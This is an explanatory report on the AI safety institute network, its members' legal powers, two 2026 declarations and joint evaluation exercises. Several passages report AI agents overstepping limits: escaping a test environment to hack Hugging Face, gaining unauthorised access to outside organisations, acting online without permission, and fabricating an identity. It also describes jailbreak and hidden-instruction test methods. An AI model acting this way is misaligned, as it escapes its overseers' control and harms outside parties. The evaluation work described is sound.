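# The International Network of AI Safety Institutes and the National Models Inside and Outside It

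## What is the Network, and how has its purpose changed?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or "the Network") is a forum in which government bodies compare how they test advanced AI systems. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025. The new name omits the word "safety", and observers disagree about how much of its original purpose the Network has kept.

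### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government or government-mandated body that studies and tests advanced AI systems. The term includes bodies with other names. The British member is now the AI Security Institute (the UK institute), the American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the US centre), and the EU takes part through the European Commission's AI Office.

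The work centers on evaluation, which means structured testing of what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. An evaluator might give a model a series of hacking exercises and count how many it solves, or ask it for help with a weapon and record how often it refuses. The work focuses mostly on frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time.

What an institute can test depends largely on its access to models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and examine it without the developer's permission. But most of the strongest models are closed, so their developers choose who can examine them. Pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before its public release, needs the developer's consent unless a law compels the developer to cooperate.

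Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, around the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted. TIME described them as a way to give the two governments the technical capacity to evaluate cutting-edge models. Without that capacity, a government has to take the companies' word. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, raises the broader concern that governments may come to depend on the companies they want to regulate for the evidence that regulation needs.

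In an early example of this capacity, the two institutes released preliminary findings in November 2024 from their pre-deployment evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic. They tested its biological and cyber capabilities, its performance on software tasks, and the safeguards meant to stop it from answering harmful requests. TIME reported that both institutes found testers could "routinely" get around the safeguards. A government that relied on the developer's own account might not have learned this.

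Demand for national institutes has continued since the first wave. Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI Security Institute. Wählisch (2026) writes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that a debate over whether attackers could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos against the country's financial system brought the issue to a wider German public. As of September, the government had not settled many of the questions that will determine what the institute can accomplish. Wählisch thinks the competition among four cities to host it matters far less than what happens when its researchers find a serious risk.

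### From Seoul to San Francisco

The move from separate institutes to a network came at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where ten countries and the EU agreed on the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. Digiworld's *Global leaders agree to launch international network of AI Safety Institutes* reported that the statement committed them to work together towards a network of publicly backed institutes. The statement's aim was "to promote the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI". *The AI Safety Institute Network*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank CFG, observed that each signatory could decide for itself what that meant and how its institute should function.

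The Network's members also differ slightly from the Seoul signatories. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul and so were potential members, as CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) pointed out, but neither was a founding member. Kenya was a founding member although it had not signed.

Shortly before the Network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed three criteria for choosing the Network's topics. A topic should be urgent and important for safety, it should suit the institutes' strengths, and joint work on it should achieve more than the institutes could separately. The paper's leading example was agreement on safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies set out how they will handle severe risks.

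The members met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024 with a broader agenda: synthetic content, the testing of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on), and risk assessment for advanced systems. They had already agreed on a mission statement, which the U.S. Department of Commerce quoted in its launch fact sheet. It describes the Network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world", whose aim is a common technical understanding "of AI safety risks and mitigations". Four priorities went with it:

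- research on AI safety
- best practices for testing and evaluating models
- common approaches to matters such as how to interpret test results
- inclusion of countries worldwide, and information sharing

At the launch, governments and philanthropies pledged "more than $11 million" for research on synthetic content, meaning images, audio, video and text that AI generates. The members' research agenda covered how well existing techniques for marking or tracing such content hold up, what new techniques might work, and how to build models that will not produce harmful kinds, such as child sexual abuse material or impersonations for fraud. The $11 million figure includes only one year of a four-year South Korean commitment of $7.2 million and one year of Australian spending, so the full pledges were larger. The United States promised $3.8 million through USAID, its foreign aid agency, which the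 next administration shut down in 2025. The Knight Foundation promised $3 million, and the AI Safety Fund and the Omidyar Network promised smaller amounts. None of the money was for the Network's own budget.

The members issued a joint statement on risk assessment, which said that an assessment of an advanced AI system should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. They committed to building a shared scientific basis on these six qualities. Reproducibility is the most demanding, since it implies that a second institute could repeat the first one's work and get the same answer, and the Network's first joint test, reported at the same meeting, had just shown how small differences in method can shift results. None of the six qualities sets a level of risk at which a developer should hold a model back.

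### A forum without authority

The Network is not based on a treaty. Its mission statement is worded as intentions ("is intended to be", "we aim to"), and the risk statement acknowledges that each member works in its own context. The Network cannot order a company to hand over a model, fine anyone, or bind a member to a finding. Any such legal powers belong to individual members, above all the EU AI Office.

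The Network also has little formal structure. The US centre, then still the US AI Safety Institute, was the first chair, and the founders left governance, structure and the frequency of meetings for discussion in San Francisco. Britain took over a leading role in December 2025 under a different title, Network Coordinator. Neither the launch fact sheet nor the British announcement of the new role mentions a secretariat, a permanent staff or a common budget. The members' own experts do the work, and technical staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test. The Network's output therefore depends on the work to which its members are willing to assign staff, and a policy change by the government of one large member can affect that output more than any decision the Network makes.

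### Three renamings

Policy changed first in Britain, where the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyber-attacks and serious crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

In June 2025, the Trump administration then renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By that point, two of the Network's most prominent members no longer called themselves AI safety institutes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the center to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards.

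The Network changed direction in early December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a UK government press release of 9 December, explains the new name as a "re-focus" that reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It argues that evaluation has to keep up with the technology, that public trust in AI depends on evaluation, and that trust drives adoption, which brings jobs and growth. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, calls trust "the foundation of progress". Adam Beaumont, the UK institute's interim director, says more simply that the Network exists because developers deploy AI systems globally, so governments have to evaluate them globally.

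Critics read the same events as a downgrading of safety. The trade news service MLex noted the omission in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), but its summary only repeated the official explanation.

The wording of the 2025 British press release gives the critics some support. The word "safety" appears only in the Network's old name. The 2024 mission statement covered risks and mitigations, while the release refers to "measuring and evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI". These are different tasks, since an evaluator can measure a capability precisely without having a view on whether anyone should release the model. The release also does not mention synthetic content or risk assessment, two of the three topics in San Francisco.

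But the members' work seems to have changed less than their vocabulary. Testing methods were among the four priorities from the start, and the first joint exercise was about method. The turn towards security also predates the new names. At the 2024 launch, the US institute set up a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments to test models for nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber risks, and the early British and American test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered two of those four. The members seem to have kept the parts of safety work that resemble measurement or national security and stopped presenting the rest as a shared goal, which is a narrower change than the general downgrading of safety they have been accused of.

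The American position has changed the most, at least in how officials state it. In February 2026 the Network published a list of testing practices on which its members agree. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US centre's parent agency, announced the list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The announcement gives the purpose of American participation as technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and adds that the centre will keep advocating for US interests.

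Some of this was present in 2024 too. President Biden's Commerce Department hoped the Network would prevent a patchwork of rules "that could hamper innovation", and Senator Chuck Schumer, in recorded remarks for the launch, warned against letting the Chinese Communist Party write the rules. China was not a member then and still isn't. But the American case in 2024 was also about safety. Gina Raimondo, Lutnick's predecessor, told the San Francisco meeting: "We can't release models that are going to endanger people." The 2026 announcement contains no similar statement.

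### Two declarations in late 2026

While the Network was moving towards measurement, some governments began to ask for more. In September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, led a call for stronger control of frontier models, citing recent cases in which AI systems had bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies for mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation with sufficient access, and governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. The call, which does not name the Network, also asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

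Half of the Network's members were among the first signatories of the call: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, through the president of the European Commission. The United States, Britain, France and Japan had not signed by 22 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), and South Korea was not on the first list either. The call stayed open, and by mid-October Komaitis counted more than 30 countries supporting it, most of them European.

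The second text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. Unlike the first, it names the Network. Its signatories give existing networks, including NAAIMES, a role in helping countries in every region compare evaluations and access the methods and results. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which might hold testing tools and results.

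The list of signatories grew within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom as of 10 November. Canada, France, Japan and the UK were the only Network members on the list at that date. Canada is the only state on both this list and the list of first signatories of the September call. The United States and South Korea are on neither.

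Companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI also signed the Paris text, which may be related to how it treats testing. The September call says "mandatory", while the Paris Call has developers support independent evaluation where appropriate, "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". It also promises strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, but the strength of that promise depends on each country's standards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth. Stanciuc adds that it contains no shared limits on risk. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States, Google and Meta did not sign.

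### A network or a central institution

The two declarations point towards different designs. The case for a new central institution rests on functions that the Network lacks. The Network can work towards common standards, slowly and by consensus, but it cannot verify that a developer or a state has kept a promise, and it has no mandate to summon governments when a model crosses some threshold. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the world urgently needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programmes. An article in Just Security agreed with the aspiration, because AI laboratories, especially American and Chinese ones, need trust and verification before they can collaborate on managing risk, but it objected that creating such a body would take too long. It said that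 ratification of the IAEA took most of a decade, and that a standing rapid-response network among the existing institutes was the more urgent need.

Komaitis objects to the design of the proposed institution, which he says "deserves more thought", although he calls the September demands for testing, standards and incident reporting essential. His model is the internet, which no single body runs. One organisation develops technical standards, regional registries coordinate address numbers, and another body coordinates domain names and other identifiers. Internet security developed in the same way. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, the United States set up a response team. Similar teams multiplied in other countries and sectors, connected from 1990 by a forum called FIRST, and the American team did not grow into a world authority.

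Applied to AI, this means building expertise in many places and making it interoperable, so that an evaluation in London can be compared with one in Nairobi. Komaitis expects a local evaluator to catch problems of language or public administration that a distant one would miss. The plan needs common standards, secure channels for sensitive information, accreditation for institutes that handle frontier systems, and controlled access to the models. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* (2026) had called for a similar "federated network" in July, arguing that political agreement will be slow but technical cooperation can start now.

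The internet comparison is weakest on access. Network operators adopted common protocols because they could not reach one another without them, whereas an AI developer can train and release a model without any institute's cooperation. Komaitis concedes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was, with a few companies controlling much of the computing power and expertise, yet his plan still needs those companies to open their models to evaluators. If they decline, the evaluators can only share findings about what the companies let them see. Access therefore has to be compelled, and in a distributed system only national or EU law can do that.

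A central institution would face a similar difficulty with states, because it would need the consent of those where the developers are based. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, which had signed neither declaration according to the September and November lists. But the United States has stayed in the Network through a change of administration, very possibly because membership requires so little of it.

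## How do the members' institutes differ?

The Network sets so few conditions for membership that governments have sent very different bodies to it. Most are research organisations that can test a closed model only if its developer agrees. The EU AI Office is also a regulator, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to models and fine developers that break the rules. South Korea divides research and regulation between its institute, which does the research, and the ministry above it, which enforces an AI law.

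| Member | Host body | Origin | Power to compel developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | European Commission | Commission decision, 2024; powers from the AI Act | Can demand information and access, order changes, restrict sales and impose fines |
| South Korea | State research institute (ETRI) | Government decision, 2024; AI Basic Act since 2026 | None itself; the science ministry can investigate and fine |
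| Japan | Government IT agency (IPA) | Government decision, 2024 | None |
| Canada | Federal industry department | Government decision, 2024 | None |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Government designation, 2024 | None |
| United Kingdom | Science and technology department | Government decision, 2023 | None |
| United States | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Government decision, 2023 | None; relies on agreements with developers |

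### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, and its powers come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce their models' risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the Office since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

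The Act arranges these powers in steps. The Office can start by demanding information. If the answers are not enough to judge whether a developer complies, or if the Office wants to investigate a risk that could spread widely across the EU market, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the developer's ordinary interface or deeper access, including to source code. If the evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market.

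Fines can reach 3% of a company's global annual turnover, or €15 million if that turnover is below €500 million. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the powers cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are, and that a company can be fined just for refusing an information request.

The Commission first used the powers in August, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. Two incidents that summer became the law's first real test. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents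 voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

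By early December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

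The main legal doubt is whether the Act's exemption for research activities covers the two incidents. Both happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that they are beyond the Office's reach. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the only regulator among the Network's institutes has the least power over the stage at which these agents escaped.

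The Office may also have too few people. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found its projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, noted criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The Office does have some testing experience, as it was one of three members that ran cybersecurity tests on AI agents for the Network (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

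### Japan, Canada, Singapore and South Korea

Japan created its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the economy ministry that also works on cybersecurity. Much of the institute's work is guidance. In September 2024 it published a guide to evaluating AI safety that lists ten points for developers to check, including toxic output, misinformation, privacy and robustness. A second guide that month covered red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Companies are free to ignore both guides. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, did little to change that. It directs businesses to cooperate with government policy and allows the government to look into harmful cases and give advice, but it contains no fines and gives the institute no power to enter a company or demand a model.

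The Canadian institute began in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, which is less than a tenth of what the UK institute receives. It belongs to the federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, which divides the research in two. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity that also coordinates the national AI strategy, funds projects that academics propose and lead. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, carries out projects that the government chooses. The arrangement draws on strong university groups in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton. It probably suits long-term questions better than quick tests of unreleased models, which need a standing team and an agreement with the developer. Canada has no law that would make such an agreement unnecessary. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence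 and Data Act lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

Singapore's national institute is part of a university. The government set up the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 with S$50 million, and the centre became the national institute in May 2024. The centre works closely with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency behind Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for large language models and the country's best-known testing tool. A user connects a model, selects sets of test questions, and gets scores. A red-teaming mode also lets the user send the same prompt to several models at once and apply automated attacks to it.

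Singapore specialises in testing models across languages. Developers test their safeguards mostly in English, and a model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply in Malay or Tamil. In late 2024 the agency ran a red-teaming challenge in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in English and in regional languages, and Singapore brought the same focus to the Network's joint tests. Its testing depends less on developers' goodwill than British pre-deployment testing does, because anyone can run Moonshot on a public model. But the results come after release, when users may already have encountered the problems.

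South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a research body under the Ministry of Science and ICT. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives it a legal basis by allowing the minister to operate a safety institute that analyses risks, develops evaluation methods, studies safety technology and works on standards. The Act also requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify and reduce risks, and to report to the ministry how they have done so. The ministry can investigate violations and order corrections.

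Korea therefore keeps research and enforcement in separate bodies under one minister. The weakness of this arrangement is its fines, which are capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. Under the EU's rules, a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million.

### Britain, the United States and the remaining members

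Newer institutes most often cite the UK's AI Security Institute as their model. It describes itself as a directorate of the science and technology department and had over 250 staff in June 2026, according to *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) reports that the UK institute has £66 million a year and priority access to public computing power, and that it pays better than the rest of the civil service.

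The money pays for research that few other members could do alone. In one study the institute compared the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes, and evaluators in the United States, use Inspect, the institute's open-source software for running evaluations.

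The US centre also depends on agreements with developers, but it is part of the government of the country where most leading developers are based. That gives the US government influence over access that the UK government does not have.

France's institute, INESIA, dates from January 2025 and coordinates existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computing research institute Inria. Australia announced an institute within its industry department in November 2025, a year after joining the Network. It is less clear whether Kenya has a comparable institute, since Wählisch counts it among the countries that do, while Bitkom leaves it off a similar list.

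### The price of voluntary access

Wählisch makes the main case against the British approach. The UK institute may discover that a model has a dangerous capability, but it cannot require the developer to strengthen safeguards, delay the release or submit the model for another test. It also needs the developer's cooperation for future tests, so it has a reason not to criticise too forcefully. The developer can mention government testing in its own report on the model without revealing what the testers found or whether they thought its response was adequate, so readers may mistake the testing for an endorsement.

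Events in September 2026 supported the first part of this criticism. Politico reported that the White House had asked American labs to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic's refusal was its second in a month.

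The Trump administration then reversed its position, and developers could again share models early without defying it, according to a Telegraph story carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days and conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted. Wählisch worried that an institute might lose access by offending a company, but in this case a request from another member's government interrupted it.

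It is harder to show that institutes soften their criticism, because outsiders cannot see unpublished findings. Some evidence suggests that the UK institute speaks plainly. It and its American counterpart disclosed how easily testers got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. In a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, the UK institute warned that AI might outpace people's means of supervising and controlling it if development continues as it is, though it called this highly uncertain. Burnham read the warning to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The government also published the letter.

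Neither example settles the matter. The letter blames no company, and weak safeguards were so common in 2024 that saying so did Anthropic little harm. A harder test would be a finding that a developer had a commercial reason to keep quiet. Developers can also limit what the public learns more directly. At the same hearing, Liam Byrne, a member of the committee, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report.

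One argument for an institute without legal powers is that developers may share more with it. Pralle and colleagues write that developers deciding whether to share an unreleased model need to know whether they are dealing with a scientific partner or a future regulator. Developers will share less if the material might end up in an enforcement case. Bitkom adds that good research helps an institute get access, because companies benefit from the skill of the people testing their models.

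The European experience supports this only in part. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but too few, and it then needed its legal powers to ask for more. However, in December the Commission was still reading their replies about incidents from the summer. A pre-deployment test has to finish before the release date, and a cooperative developer can arrange access much faster than a regulator can compel it.

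The British government has so far kept to the voluntary approach. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published the day after the institute's letter, Burnham calls for independent experts to check how developers manage risk, but asks companies for transparency and offers them the institute's evaluations. The announcement also mentions a further £500 million in the Budget to cover frontier testing, cyber defence, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

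### Germany's choice

Germany decided in June 2026 to found an institute, more than two years after it endorsed the Seoul Statement. The institute started as a "virtual" body with staff from two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers security, and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) covers safety. On 31 August the government chose Berlin for this first phase. It has promised a larger institute with a wider remit later, but as of August it had not settled the legal form or the permanent location.

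The dispute is about whether the institute should have a wider remit. Bitkom wants it to study only the threats frontier models could pose to national security and sovereignty: offensive hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and mass manipulation. It would leave employment, consumer protection, privacy and ethics to other authorities, and give the institute no regulatory role. It asks for at least €100 million over the first two years and €75 million a year after that, released only as the institute recruits leading researchers. According to Wählisch, researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want the institute to also cover privacy, ethics, human oversight, and the use of AI in workplaces, healthcare, public services and policing.

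Bitkom represents companies that a regulator would supervise, so it has an interest in the answer. It also treats the institute's powers and its range of subjects as a single question. Developers' fear of sharing secrets is a reason to deny the institute enforcement powers, but it has little to do with how many subjects the institute studies. A researcher who tests hiring software already on sale does not need an unreleased model from OpenAI. The better argument for a narrow remit is that few people can evaluate frontier models well, and an institute that spreads them over hospitals, policing and employment may do none of the work properly.

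The government has accepted the case for a purely scientific institute, but its temporary arrangement conflicts with that case because both agencies involved have enforcement roles. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced in July that it would coordinate enforcement of the AI Act in Germany, and the BSI has enforcement powers in information security. Pralle and colleagues point out that a developer might fear the Bundesnetzagentur would use confidential information from a test to ask the European Commission to act. They suggest the institute might share only general findings with the two agencies, and nothing about a particular developer.

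That would protect access, but if researchers may pass on only general findings, they could not report that a particular model can help someone build a weapon. Wählisch asks which authority could demand corrective action when the institute finds a serious threat, and when the institute must involve the BSI, the Bundesnetzagentur or the EU AI Office. Wählisch also wants an independent process for reviewing the institute's own incidents. Public testers need oversight too, since agents under test at the UK institute took unauthorised actions online in July 2026.

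Germany could keep ordinary test results confidential and still require the institute to refer severe risks to a named regulator, under conditions that developers know in advance. Some developers would probably share less as a result. But the AI Office could then use its own powers to examine the model, at least after the developer had put it on the European market.

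## What have the members' joint tests shown?

The Network's joint testing exercises are mostly about how far a regulator should trust another institute's test results. The members have published three, dated November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In each, several institutes tested the same models and compared their methods. They did not try to establish whether any model was fit for release. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores are out of date, but the reasons they differed still matter to anyone who runs such a test.

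### The pilot

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers). One of these, GSM8K, consists of school maths word problems. The three teams used nearly the same setup, showing the model eight worked examples and having it reason step by step before answering. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Yet the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the American one.

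The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They found two causes. One was output parsing, the step in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's reasoning. The other was the limit on tokens, the words and parts of words that a model writes. If the program picks out the wrong number, or the text stops before the answer, a correct solution counts as a mistake. After these differences were fixed, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

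The error rate was 10.1% in Singapore's first run and 3.8% in the corrected one, so about six in ten of the model's apparent mistakes came from faults in the test. Singapore might never have noticed these faults if it had worked alone, because an accuracy of 89.9% is believable.

The second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The teams scored it with F1, which combines precision P (how much of what the model gave was right) and recall R (how much of the right answer it gave) as 2PR/(P+R). Britain got 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the United States 82.7.

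This time no team had made an error, but their prompts differed. The British team gave basic instructions with no examples, and the Singaporean team gave basic instructions with four examples. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, wrote more prescriptive instructions and spent extra time improving them. Britain and the United States reported margins of error of 0.4 and 0.3 points, yet their scores were 9.4 points apart. The margins evidently didn't account for the choice of prompt, which affected the scores far more than chance did. The members' remedy was to report the spread of scores across different prompting strategies.

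The US institute also ran a third benchmark in fourteen languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the benchmark's worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered the scores in the other languages. The members concluded that they needed native speakers and designed the next exercise around them.

### Ten languages and an AI judge

The second exercise, which the members presented in Paris in February 2025, tested whether a model's safeguards still work in languages other than English. Singapore and Japan led this part. The members took about 700 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules). They translated these into nine other languages, which produced over 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large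 and Gemma 2, and annotators at the institutes judged whether each response was acceptably safe and relevant.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean acceptability of 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, without identifying which is which. Other languages generally scored slightly below English, and all stayed within about 10–15% of it. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, with acceptability of only about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one of the models. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

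People read slowly, so evaluators often have a second AI model grade the responses. To test how well this works, the members had a model grade the same responses as the human annotators. Their grades differed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, and Telugu, at 15.0%.

The judge's most common error was missing harmful help that followed a warning. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it included a warning, but the human annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the act.

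In Japanese, the judge's disagreement with people was larger than the gap between languages that the exercise was meant to measure. A judge that errs more in one language than in another can create such a gap or hide it. Something like this seems to have happened. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) notes that the automated results looked fairly comparable across languages until human reviewers found discrepancies, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi.

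The human labels had weaknesses too, because most languages had only a few annotators. The results also come from a single run, and translation changed what some prompts tested. For example, Canada's annotators judged the Cantonese responses from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where T.S. Eliot's copyright expired in 2016. A prompt about copyright in *The Waste Land* therefore no longer described anything illegal.

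Britain led a smaller part on cybersecurity, which tested one model on two benchmarks. The first had 800 samples (40 tasks in two languages, with ten attempts at each) and the second had 130,000 (13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each). The members agreed on prompts and software beforehand, so they avoided much of the reconciling that the pilot had needed.

### Testing agents

By July 2025 the members had moved on to testing AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led tests in nine languages for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were requests to do something harmful. Others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or with a trap, such as a password in a text that the agent had to post online.

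*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports mean pass rates of about 46% for a larger closed model and 23% for a smaller open-weight one. These rates are far below the scores from the second exercise, but they do not measure safety alone, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in execution failures.

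The numbers are also imprecise. Each model attempted 156 tasks per language, once each. If those tasks were a random sample, the 95% margin of error around a pass rate of 46% would be 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156), or about plus or minus 8 percentage points. Small differences between languages are therefore weak evidence that a model performs better in one than in another.

Another problem was that some agents noticed the tools were simulated. One agent created a fake identity, used it to apply for a US Social Security number, and then described this as an exercise with a fictional character. It is hard to tell what such an agent would do if it believed the application was real.

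Two AI judges graded the agents, and on average they disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time, according to UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. The judges were usually more lenient than people. When an agent started on a malicious task and then stopped to ask for clarification, people marked it as a fail, but some judges passed it because it had not finished the task. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

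Britain's part of the joint testing, on cybersecurity, examined how test settings affect a model's measured skill. The UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia started from a common set-up and changed one setting at a time. Most changes, such as removing a single tool, made little difference. But raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, lowered one model's success rate and did not affect the other's. The members therefore recommend a quick trial on a few tasks to choose settings for each model.

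They also advise setting the token limit above the point where more tokens stop helping. In this exercise, doubling it from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, though a stronger model might have used the extra tokens. Repeating each task up to about five times made the results steadier, but further attempts barely helped. Faults in the test computers affected 13–40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so the scores may have understated the agents' skill, as the first Singaporean maths score did in the pilot.

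### One test, built twice

South Korea and Singapore then examined whether two institutes would get the same result if each built the same agent test independently, a question the third exercise had left open. They agreed on the scenarios and marking criteria, wrote separate software, and looked for leaks in routine office work with no attacker involved.

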